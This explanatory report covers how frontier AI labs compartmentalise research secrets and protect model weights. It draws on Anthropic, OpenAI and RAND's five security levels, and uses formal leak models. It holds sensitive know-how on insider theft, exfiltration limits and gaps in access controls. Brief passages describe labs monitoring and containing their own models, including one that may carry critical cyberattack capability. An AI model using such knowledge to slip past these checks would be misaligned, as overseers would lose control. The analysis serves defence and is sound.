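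The logs are more useful when everyone runs jobs on the same cluster with the same data and tests, because a researcher can copy a colleague's job, change one setting and be fairly confident that the change caused any difference in the result. On separate clusters, she would also have to rule out differences in software and data.

Researchers who have permission to use a cluster may still have to wait for it. According to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), Google's researchers have to get in line for its computing, which has become very valuable now that companies such as Anthropic and Meta have deals to use Google's chips. Keeping experiment records closed does more harm when chips are scarce, because a team that unknowingly repeats a failed run uses chips that another team could have used to test a new idea.

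### Anthropic's rule for compute multipliers

Anthropic began to close off some of its research when it had only about 150 employees. In Patel's 2023 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that over the previous few months the company had told only the people who needed to know about each "compute multiplier". A compute multiplier is a change to a model's design that makes training more efficient. A multiplier that doubled efficiency would let a lab with 10,000 chips train a model as if it had 20,000.

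Under this rule, quite a few people could leak one multiplier, but very few could leak them all. Amodei compared the arrangement to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. Some people will always have broad access, because someone has to combine the multipliers in a single model. Their loyalty matters even more than before, although the company has fewer of them to watch.

Patel asked whether the secrets of training a model were more like a blueprint or like the skill people pick up by working in a laboratory. Amodei answered that some were like a one-line equation and others were more complicated, and that compartments were the best protection for both kinds. It is hard to think of a better protection for the one-line secrets, since an employee can simply remember them.

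Amodei then said that if a company has 1,000 people and everyone knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy as well. He offered no data, but arithmetic supports the general idea. If each employee independently had a 0.3% chance of being a leaker, a company of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of employing at least one, and a company of 150 would have about a 36% chance. Anthropic therefore introduced its rule when it was small enough that it could plausibly have had no leakers, which is the best time to do it because a compartment can't make people forget what they already know.

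Amodei was much less confident about protecting model weights. Anthropic wanted an attack on its systems to cost more than training a rival model from scratch, but he said it had not reached that goal. If a government made stealing the weights its top priority, he expected it to succeed.

Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner wrote the following year. He claimed that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or silos. Either he was generalizing from labs more open than Anthropic, or Anthropic's compartments leaked more than its chief executive believed. Neither man gave figures for how many people knew a particular secret.

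Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough, even if more needed the basic idea. If he is right, a compartment for methods could include only a small part of the technical staff, and a lab could vet and monitor everyone in it. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell investments. People in the industry had told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms kept their secrets.

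Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States should accept slower research in return for better security, because keeping a national lead at 90% of the speed is better than having competitors steal all of the progress. He assumed that strict security would work and slow research by about 10%, and that without it everything would be lost, but he didn't present evidence for either figure. He was more convincing about incentives. A lab that slows itself down by 10% bears the whole delay and may fall behind its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Labs may therefore choose weaker security than the public would want.

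### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI reportedly used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. This account comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, and from other outlets' summaries of that report.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the tent separated code, data and even conversations between teams. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only cleared employees could discuss o1 in communal parts of the office. An engineer who wanted to ask a colleague about it over lunch would first have had to check that everyone within earshot was in the tent. Defense contractors solve this problem with secure rooms, but it is much harder to solve in an open-plan office.

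One person told the Financial Times, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." The complaint suggests that each tent covered too much information and admitted too few people. Suppose an engineer needed to know how much memory o1 would use so that she could set up machines for it. If the whole project were in a single tent, OpenAI could either show her all of it, including secrets she didn't need, or refuse and leave her to guess.

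The same person said that OpenAI later let more staff see the parts of a project they needed, but not the rest. This probably made the access lists longer while letting each newcomer see less of the project. Defense programs do something similar when they divide a compartment into sub-compartments. If OpenAI could give the engineer only the memory figures, she could do her job and the project would lose very little secrecy.

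The public evidence that tenting slowed work is thin. SiliconANGLE wrote that compartments had allegedly made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development, and Maginative wrote that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. But both outlets were summarizing the same report, and the only employee comment they quote is about everything or nothing. OpenAI finished o1 under tenting, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have finished sooner without it.

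Accounts also differ on why OpenAI tightened its security. The company said the changes were part of a broader investment and denied that any specific incident had prompted them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the newspaper's sources agreed the work had begun in 2024, but said it sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

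OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tents would have done almost nothing to stop it, because a competitor can collect a model's answers through the public product. Tents protect against leaks, such as an employee describing an unreleased training method to a competitor. DeepSeek's success may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that competitors were close enough for such a leak to matter.

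The Decoder reports that DeepSeek employees must hand over their passports and can't travel freely outside China. This makes it harder for a foreign company or spy agency to recruit them, but it doesn't reduce what each of them knows.

### The insiders that Anthropic's weight security covers

Anthropic has been more specific about model weights than about methods. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include security measures meant to protect weights from most attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "basic insiders" among these attackers but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a government.

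The labels are misleading because Anthropic defines the first two groups by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the finance department who can't get such access is therefore a basic insider.

ASL-3 therefore includes a commitment to strong protection against employees who would have to break into the relevant systems, but not against those who already have access. This second group includes the people who could steal the weights most easily, and it could be large if many researchers can request access.

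Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 standard mainly because it could not rule out that the new model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A government that can recruit spies inside Anthropic probably doesn't need that help, so ASL-3 wasn't meant to stop it from stealing the weights. The same government might still want them for other reasons, such as catching up in AI.

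Some of the controls should make theft harder even for the insiders the standard doesn't cover. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A dishonest researcher would need to deceive or recruit a colleague, and investigators could start with the requester and the approver.

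Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying a 200-gigabyte model would take more than two days, which would give the security team time to notice. The company described the first version of this control as preliminary and has not published the actual limit. The control works for weights because the files are enormous, but it wouldn't stop someone from describing a compute multiplier in a short email.

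The standard focuses on weights, but Anthropic says a broader security program covers other intellectual property, which would include its methods. It gives few details about that program. As of May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. This is one of the few published measures of the resources a lab devotes to protection, although it leaves out the time other employees spend complying with security measures.

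### Anthropic's trial of extreme security

In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a "mock secure research environment", a very small imitation of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. The company wanted to measure how much the stricter rules would slow its researchers, as well as their effect on security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its old safety targets, the plan included isolated networks, a few controlled routes for remote connections and matching physical security.

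Isolating a lab's network would change a researcher's daily work even if all staff kept their current access. She might be unable to look up an error message online, download a free software library or fix a failed job from home, and she might need approval to bring each new tool onto the network. Isolation would make it harder for her to learn from people outside the lab, as compartments would with colleagues.

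Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of the necessary parts and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15. On May 5, it moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could first work on more ordinary security improvements. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) said that early discussions had left the company "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It also said that powerful AI might arrive by then, so the strictest security might not be ready when the company most needed it.

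By October 19, Anthropic had built its prototype and considered the main parts of the goal broadly achieved. It had focused mostly on environments where staff could do real kinds of work and test how much this reduced their productivity, rather than on the physical security that the original plan called for. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun using them.

The October update gives no figure for lost productivity. Anthropic could give the same tasks to people in the normal and the isolated environments and compare how long they took, which could provide much better evidence than complaints from employees. A small, short trial would probably still miss some of the loss. It could measure the extra hour that someone spends getting a software library approved, but not the idea that she never has because she didn't see a colleague's work.

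Anthropic said it plans to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon. This is more optimistic than its statement in May, but inference is easier to isolate than research. A finished model mostly needs to receive questions and send back answers, so engineers can limit it to one narrow, guarded connection. Researchers constantly change their code and tools, so they would need many more exceptions.

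While testing these restrictions, Anthropic has kept its security plans open to staff. The public roadmap leaves out passages that might reveal valuable methods or help attackers, but all full-time employees can read the complete version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. Anthropic explains that many of its goals require people in different departments to work together.

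This openness means a spy on the full-time staff could read about planned defenses and look for gaps. But it is hard for employees to carry out a plan they can't see, and those who know what the company has promised can complain when it falls behind. Anthropic seems to decide case by case how widely to share a secret. A training method may be useful to only a few teams, while a security plan affects nearly everyone.

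The roadmap also includes a goal of "eyes on everything" by January 2027. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behavior by employees and AI models. If this works, the company might be able to leave more information open and rely on catching people who misuse it. But the records would be a tempting target, because anyone who could read them all would know about nearly every important project.

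### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI has said that security measures delayed its research, though most of them were meant to contain AI models rather than restrict employees. The delays followed an incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

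On August 7, OpenAI announced further pauses because of Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments and limits on networks and tools.

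Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the effects. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

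Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but the company's own posts said only that it might be. Fortune also reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had made the work more urgent.

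Restricting access accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI also used the two-week pause to expand its monitoring, and it was holding back the largest run partly to gather more evidence about how its models behaved. But some of the changes would affect insiders too. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps all the time. Shared services help make a common cluster convenient, so researchers probably lost some of that convenience.

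OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though this varied a lot by type of work. It did not publish similar estimates for isolating its research or for the time its staff spent waiting.

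## Formal models of the trade-off between secrecy and shared knowledge

No frontier lab has published figures for how many secrets its compartments keep from leaking or how many ideas they prevent. Formal models can't supply those figures, but they can help researchers work out which matter most.

### A lab with 20 secrets

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A lab has 1,000 staff and 20 equally valuable secrets, and each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they know. If everyone knows everything, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. One leak loses all 20 secrets, so the expected loss is 12.6 secrets a year.

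Now suppose the lab divides its staff into 20 teams of 50, and each team knows one secret. Each secret has a 4.9% chance of leaking (1 − 0.999^50), so the expected loss falls to about one secret. But the chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, because each of the 1,000 people is as likely to leak as before. Compartments reduce how much each leak reveals but not how often leaks happen, so a lab that judged them by whether leaks had stopped would wrongly conclude that they had failed.

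The lab also hires ten system administrators who can open every file. The expected loss rises only to about 1.2 secrets, since 60 people rather than 50 can now leak each one. But there is again a 1% chance each year that an administrator gives away all 20 at once. Without the administrators, losing all 20 in one year would take at least one leaker in each of the 20 teams. A lab that could survive losing one secret but not all 20 should worry much more about the 1% chance than about the extra 0.2 secrets. Real administrators have sometimes had this kind of access.

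Compartments have a drawback when two secrets are worth more together, such as a way to clean training data and a model design that works only on clean data. Twenty secrets form 190 pairs. With open access, any employee could notice any pair, but with one secret per person, nobody could notice any. Switching to compartments saves about 11.7 secrets a year and hides 190 pairs, so it is worthwhile if being able to see a pair is worth less than about 6% of a secret on average. With 40 secrets there would be 780 pairs, and the break-even point would fall to about 3%. The average pair might also be worth less, though, because most secrets in a large lab have little to do with each other.

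The lab could instead tell each person two secrets, which is enough for about five people to see every pair. Or it could keep one secret per person and add five senior researchers who know everything.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing all 20 | Pairs some researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 12.6 secrets | 63% | 190 |
| One secret each | 1.0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
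| One secret each, plus ten administrators | 1.2 | 1% | 0 |
| Two secrets each | 1.9 | Almost 0 | 190 |
| One secret each, plus five senior researchers | 1.1 | 0.5% | 190 |

Relying on the five senior researchers is less efficient than it looks, because each of them has 190 pairs of secrets to think about, while a person with two secrets has only one. They would also be the people a spy most wanted to recruit.

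### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that people leak independently. Suppose instead that the staff belong to circles of ten friends who leak together, perhaps because a competitor hires them as a team, and that each circle has a 0.1% chance of leaking. In the open lab, ten people leaking the same secrets do no more damage than one, so the expected loss falls from 12.6 secrets to 1.9. If each circle's members work in ten different compartments, the compartmented lab's expected loss is still about one secret, only half the open lab's. If they all work on the same secret, however, the expected loss falls to 0.1 secrets, about a nineteenth of the open lab's.

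Secrets also differ in value, and more people may need the most valuable ones. Suppose one secret is worth as much as the other 19 combined, and 500 people need it for their work. That secret has a 39% chance of leaking each year, which raises the lab's expected loss from 5% to about 22% of the total value of its secrets. This is still well below the open lab's 63%, but most of the remaining risk comes from a single compartment with too many members to offer much protection.

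People also gossip. If each person describes their project's secret to four colleagues on other projects, about 250 people will know each secret, and the expected loss rises to 4.4 secrets. But each person will also know roughly five secrets and can see ten pairs of them, which restores some of the collaboration that the compartments prevented.

### Pairs and hubs in criminal groups

Criminal groups face a similar problem, because members who know about each other can cooperate better but can also give each other away. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) worked out which arrangement of knowledge serves a criminal group best. In their model, the secrets are facts about the members, such as their identities or evidence of their crimes. If Ann gives Bob incriminating evidence about herself, he can punish her for not cooperating, so she is more likely to cooperate. But if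 the police catch Bob, they can find Ann too.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 draft of *How to Organize Crime* illustrates the trade-off with a four-person group that gains one unit when a member confides in someone and loses two units when the police catch a member. A and B each have a 25% chance of direct capture, so they should confide in each other. C and D face a higher risk, and each can confide either in the other or in the A–B pair. The police have about a 44% chance of catching at least one of A and B, which would expose anyone who had confided in them. If C and D each have a 30% chance of capture, they should form their own pair. If they each have a 60% chance, both should confide in A or B, who become an information hub.

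The same pattern holds in larger groups. When everyone faces a similar risk, the best structure is either separate pairs or no sharing. When risks differ enough, the members most likely to be caught should confide in a hub of the one or two safest members. Members at intermediate risk may do better in pairs of their own.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, added the chance that a captured member gives up the people they know about. If everyone faces the same risk, members should confide in each other when

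t > kγα(1 − α)

where t is the benefit of one member confiding, k is the cost of losing a member, γ is the chance that a captive gives someone up, and α is the chance of direct capture. The α(1 − α) part is the chance that the police catch the confidant but don't directly catch the person who confided. With a 10% chance of capture, a 50% chance of talking and a cost of 10 units per lost member, a link costs 0.45 units.

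When the police get better at interrogation, a group with a hub may at first keep the same number of links but move some members from the hub into pairs. The group gives up links only when interrogation improves further. A lab facing more skillful recruiters might likewise reduce the reach of its best-informed people before it cuts total sharing.

But these models make small cells look better than they would be in a lab, because in the models confiding in one person brings the full benefit and confiding in a second adds nothing. This makes sense if the purpose of confiding is to give someone a hold over you. In research, the second colleague may have the missing part of an idea, so a lab of isolated pairs would lose most of the benefit of having 1,000 researchers.

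The advice about hubs applies better to labs. If somebody must have broad access, it should be the person least likely to leak. Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest in the draft that their results could help firms whose competitors poach well-informed staff. They also considered police who look for criminal activity rather than watching particular people. The best hub may then be someone who commits no crimes, which resembles one theory about the Mafia's leadership. A lab might similarly keep its best-informed employees out of jobs that involve constant contact with competitors.

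### Stars, wheels and open networks

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, studied who should talk to whom in a covert network. They scored each possible network on efficiency and secrecy. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas. Efficiency is one divided by the average number of steps a message takes between two members. Secrecy is the share of the network that is expected to stay hidden after the authorities find one member. The best network has the highest product of the two.

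In a network of ten people where everyone talks to everyone, a message always takes one step, so efficiency is 1. In a star, nine people talk only to a person at the center, so a message takes 1.8 steps on average and efficiency falls to 0.56. If the authorities find one person at random and have a 20% chance of detecting each of that person's contacts, the secrecy score is 0.72 for the open network and 0.86 for the star. Multiplying efficiency by secrecy gives 0.72 for the open network and 0.48 for the star, so the open network scores higher. If the chance of detecting a contact is 80%, the products are 0.18 and 0.42, and the star scores higher. Under these formulas, the ranking changes at exactly 50%, however large the network is.

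This result means that sharing everything can be the best choice even for people hiding from the police. But the star's secrecy score is an average. In a star of ten people, the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of finding the center first, and if they detect every contact, they then find everyone. A lab with one director who sees all its projects would have the same weakness, much like the lab with ten administrators.

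The best shape changes again if well-connected people are easier to find. An open network then scores zero if the authorities detect every contact of the person they find, because finding one member exposes everyone. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers found that reinforced rings and wheels do best. In a wheel, members form a ring and also talk to someone in the middle. If efficiency depends on the two members who are farthest apart rather than on the average, the best shapes look more like the wings of a windmill. The best shape also depends on how much weight secrecy gets. Multiplying secrecy by efficiency gives them equal weight, so a lab that feared a catastrophic theft would need a different formula.

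Real covert groups may not follow this advice. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*, the networks behind attacks in Madrid and at five places in Southeast Asia grew denser as they prepared, and they don't seem to have reorganized much for secrecy. One explanation is that rearranging relationships takes time away from the attack, so groups that feel safe don't do it. Labs may have the same problem, since colleagues who already work well together are hard to split up.

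### Dividing trade secrets among employees

Economists have also modeled ordinary companies, whose employees can take a secret to a competitor by changing jobs. Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, showed that a firm whose secrets have weak legal protection may profit by sharing them with fewer employees, even if this makes production less efficient. Limiting access helps most when it reduces efficiency only slightly and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. A plausible reason is that a competitor with the secret does little harm when competition is weak, while in a price war it would earn too little from the secret to pay much for the employee.

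Rønde also found that giving employees different information is more profitable than giving some of them more than others. In the 20-secret lab, if 50 people know all 20 secrets and everyone else knows none, 50 people could still leak each secret, so the expected loss is the same as with 20 separate teams. But there is now a 4.9% chance of losing all 20. Separate teams are therefore better if a competitor gains much more from a complete set of secrets than from the same secrets one at a time.

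Managers make this kind of division difficult. In *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms*, Zabojnik (2002) assumed that each manager knows the secrets of their own level and every level below it, and used this to examine how many secrets a firm should accumulate, how well it should protect them and how much it should pay people. Defense programs with umbrella access work in much the same way. Because managers in such an organization always know more than the workers below them, the firm can follow Rønde's advice among workers at the same level but not between workers and managers.

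A firm can also try to discourage employees from leaving with what they know. Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, compared rules, pay schemes and structural isolation, and concluded that keeping secrets in these ways is difficult and costly. Rules can limit where people work and whom they talk to, while deferred stock options or pensions give them a reason to stay. Klein (2023), in *Trade secret protection, multinational firms and international trade*, modeled firms that use incentives to stop employees from taking secrets, where some firms need to expose their staff to more secrets than others.

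For loyalty to replace compartments in the 20-secret lab, each person's yearly chance of leaking would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000 to bring the expected loss under open access down to one secret. Better pay might still be worthwhile, especially for the ten administrators, because compartments don't limit their access.

The models mostly treat the harm from compartments as lower efficiency or less trust, but people who work under restrictions may notice delays more. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) examined a similar trade-off and included interviews at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard. The researchers expected staff to complain that restrictions led to worse decisions or less creativity, but staff more often complained about delays. Delays matter because companies also protect their inventions by getting to market first, and security that slows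 development can use up that lead. However, the interviews could easily miss lost ideas, as could Anthropic's trial of isolated networks.

### Which results hold up

In all the models, spreading information helps an organization work but makes it more vulnerable. This isn't independent evidence of a trade-off, because the models assume it from the start. The more informative result is that the best amount of secrecy varies with circumstances in every model. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers recommend complete openness when contacts are hard to detect, and Rønde finds little benefit in restrictions that make production much less efficient.

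The value of a well-chosen hub is also fairly consistent across the models. Hubs appear in the work on criminals and on covert communication, although for different reasons. The number of people each member should deal with varies more. Baccara and Bar-Isaac often get pairs because a second link is worthless in their model, while Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers can get a network of any size in which everyone talks to everyone, because every extra link shortens the path between two people. A lab would need to know how much an extra colleague's knowledge adds, which experiments on networks can measure more directly.

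The models also leave out oversight. In the 20-secret lab, a safety team that needs access to every compartment would add to the risk just as the ten administrators do, but the example does not include the benefit of catching dangers.

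## Expert judgment: RAND's five levels of protection for AI research secrets

Anyone who models leaks has to make assumptions about how likely people are to leak and how well compartments hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked people who work in security questions like these in a study RAND published in July 2026 on how to protect algorithmic insights.

### How the experts gave their views

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco. Ten experts attended in person and ten took part remotely in their own time. Two weeks beforehand, participants received worksheets with questions about which attacks were feasible and which defenses would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

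The final list has 44 attacks, 38 of them from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees, and drawing them out of current employees in friendly conversation.

Experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that they thought it easy or common. The researchers compared these scores with similar ones for defenses and used the gaps to adjust the protection at each level. Readers can't check this step because the appendix the report cites for the full scores doesn't contain them.

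Most of the participants were security specialists. Four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three on attacks that use human sources, such as bribery. Only one was an AI researcher and one worked on AI safety. The worksheets also covered attacks and defenses rather than the research work lost to security measures. The group's views on how a spy would get in therefore deserve more weight than its views on what researchers would lose. A security engineer knows how long an access request takes but is less likely to know how often researchers solve a problem by reading another team's notes.

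### Why ideas need compartments more than weights do

RAND's earlier scheme for weights requires, from its second level upward, that they be kept only on servers and never on laptops. This rule prevents many kinds of theft. Ideas are too scattered for such a rule, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartments to limit how many ideas each person and machine holds.

In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, study co-author Sella Nevo explained why short access lists matter. Suppose the head of a lab is 98% sure that each of 50 employees would never steal the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one would steal them is nearly two-thirds. The 98% is an illustration, and Nevo doubted that any lab head could be that sure of 50 people.

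Cutting the list to ten people would reduce the chance of a leak to about 18%. A lab may be able to do this for weights, but not for a training technique that 200 engineers use every day. In that case, the lab can only try to ensure that few of those engineers also know the other techniques.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each lab to draw its own boundaries, but they give examples, such as a boundary between new model designs and techniques for processing training data. In the imaginary lab with 20 secrets, this boundary would separate the data-cleaning method from the model design that depends on it.

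### The five levels

Each level includes all the protections below it and should stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How compartments work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | There are none |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Managers informally limit sharing to people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal access lists, which software enforces |
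| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Each compartment also has its own encryption keys |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | The most sensitive compartments also have separate sites and staff |

Level 3 is the first level that covers insiders. A lab at level 2 may limit what a dishonest employee can take, but it shouldn't expect to stop the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less confident about level 5 than about the others, and say only that a lab at level 5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the attacks that level covers.

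At level 3, each compartment gets a codeword that doesn't describe its contents, and members sign a separate secrecy agreement for it. Software monitors for information moving between compartments. Staff can't use their own devices for AI research or plug in USB drives. The company screens new hires for sensitive roles and randomly checks how people handle secrets. The company can also have software assemble the parts of a secret method only while a job is running and then restrict access to the result. This could help a lab such as Anthropic combine its compute multipliers, but when a combination fails, a person still has to work out why and may need to see all the parts.

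Level 4 is designed to confine a spy to one compartment if a foreign government succeeds in getting one hired. The operating system tracks copies of secret files and blocks them from leaving, and even a user with special privileges in one compartment can't read files in another. The most sensitive production systems have no connection to the internet, much like the isolated environments in Anthropic's prototype. Employees need approval for foreign travel and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They can't use AI coding assistants that send code to an outside company.

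Two level 4 measures could create new problems. People in highly privileged jobs must rotate and take vacations so that a substitute might notice misuse, but each substitute is another person with broad access. The lab also plants slightly altered versions of secrets, including training recipes, so that it can trace a leak. A researcher who builds on an altered recipe by mistake could waste an expensive training run.

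At level 5, people with access to the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, or in a closely related set. This limit is stricter than the Defense Department's rules, which let a manager with umbrella access see everything under it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the limit would be particularly hard to apply in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Buildings must meet the same standards as the government's SCIFs, nobody can work on the secrets from home, and some staff may have to live on or next to the site.

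Level 5 also limits some secrets to people with a clearance, or something equivalent, from a single country, so a lab could lose access to some of its own foreign researchers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes a lighter option, in which investigators check for things such as links to foreign intelligence without issuing a formal clearance. This might let a company vet the people in a compartment without adopting the whole government system.

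### Dr. Chen asks about a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through an imaginary company. The company's training team has developed a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data because her team is deciding what to prioritize next.

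If the company has no protection, she messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe and the analysis behind it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. She saves a copy on her laptop. An attacker who gets into the laptop or any of those people's accounts gains a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs.

At level 1, she reads the full recipe in the training team's files. The company now encrypts messages and keeps logs, but every employee can open those files, so an attacker needs only one employee's login.

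At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who takes over her account gets that summary and her own team's files, but not the recipe.

By level 3, the training compartment has the codeword ALPINE and hers is SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner has to authorize a reply, which an ALPINE researcher writes as a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. An attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems gets only the summary from ALPINE, and an insider who asks one compartment after another for material will probably trigger more alerts.

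Level 4 requires two people from ALPINE to approve her request. Her copy contains a marker that can identify her if the copy leaks, and any document she bases on it inherits its restrictions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers would learn nothing about ALPINE, because ALPINE's files have different encryption keys. This is a slight exaggeration, since the summary would be on SUMMIT's servers by then.

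At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. An attacker who wants both teams' secrets has to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each site.

From level 2 upward, Dr. Chen gets little more than an answer to the question she asked. She can't see the recipe's techniques and settings or the analysis that produced them, so she can't check whether the summary is right. If the recipe works by showing the model difficult documents last, and her team has been throwing those documents away, she would notice the problem if she read the recipe. The person writing her summary doesn't know how her team filters its data, so they may not think to mention that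 the recipe uses difficult documents.

The largest loss of information therefore comes at level 2, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as a minimal burden. They may well be right about the time, since her request needs only a couple of extra messages. At the higher levels, she mostly gets the same summary, but it is better protected and takes longer to reach her.

At least up to level 4, a lab can decide how many people to admit to a compartment separately from how strictly to guard it. It could put Dr. Chen on ALPINE's access list and still encrypt the compartment's files, log every copy and ban USB drives. She could then read the recipe, but one more person would be able to leak it. At level 5, she would probably have to choose between ALPINE and SUMMIT.

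Dr. Chen knows that the recipe exists. If she had never heard of it, she could come across it while browsing at level 1, but not at any higher level.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts strongly agreed that a lab needs fairly sophisticated compartments to protect its insights. They also overwhelmingly agreed that the main risks come from insiders and from spies who target people rather than computers. They worried about employees accidentally giving away secrets at a conference or over drinks.

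Experts disagreed little about levels 1 and 2, which mostly consist of measures that security professionals already consider good practice. At higher levels, their opinions differed partly by professional background. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against foreign governments. Intelligence officers may know about attacks that others have never seen, but they have also spent their careers in organizations that accept these restrictions as normal.

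The experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be a heavy burden, and those who stressed the burden generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden for a particular organization.

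Both sides could be right, depending on the size of a lab's lead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lab's methods are eight months ahead of its competitor's and strict compartments would slow its research by 10%. It would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year. A theft of all its methods would erase all eight months, so compartments are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 15 percentage points. If the lab is only two months ahead, they have to reduce it by more than 60 points. The lab with 20 secrets cut its expected loss by about 58 points, which would easily justify compartments with an eight-month lead but not quite with a two-month lead.

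The workshop participants' agreement about compartments is informed opinion about what should work, from people who have seen many attacks and defenses. The participants didn't compare leaks at labs with and without compartments, or time researchers working at different protection levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe restrictions as "noticeable" at level 3 and expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how organizations operate, but they don't estimate how much research a lab would lose. They also leave each organization to decide which insights are worth protecting.

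There seems to be no published criticism of the study yet, but a separate RAND report, based partly on interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, warns that overly strict government security requirements could limit innovation and make it harder for small firms to compete. Like Aschenbrenner, Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a lab that tightens security alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If all the leading labs slowed down by 10% together, none would lose 1.2 months a year to the others, though they could still lose ground to labs in countries that didn't join them.

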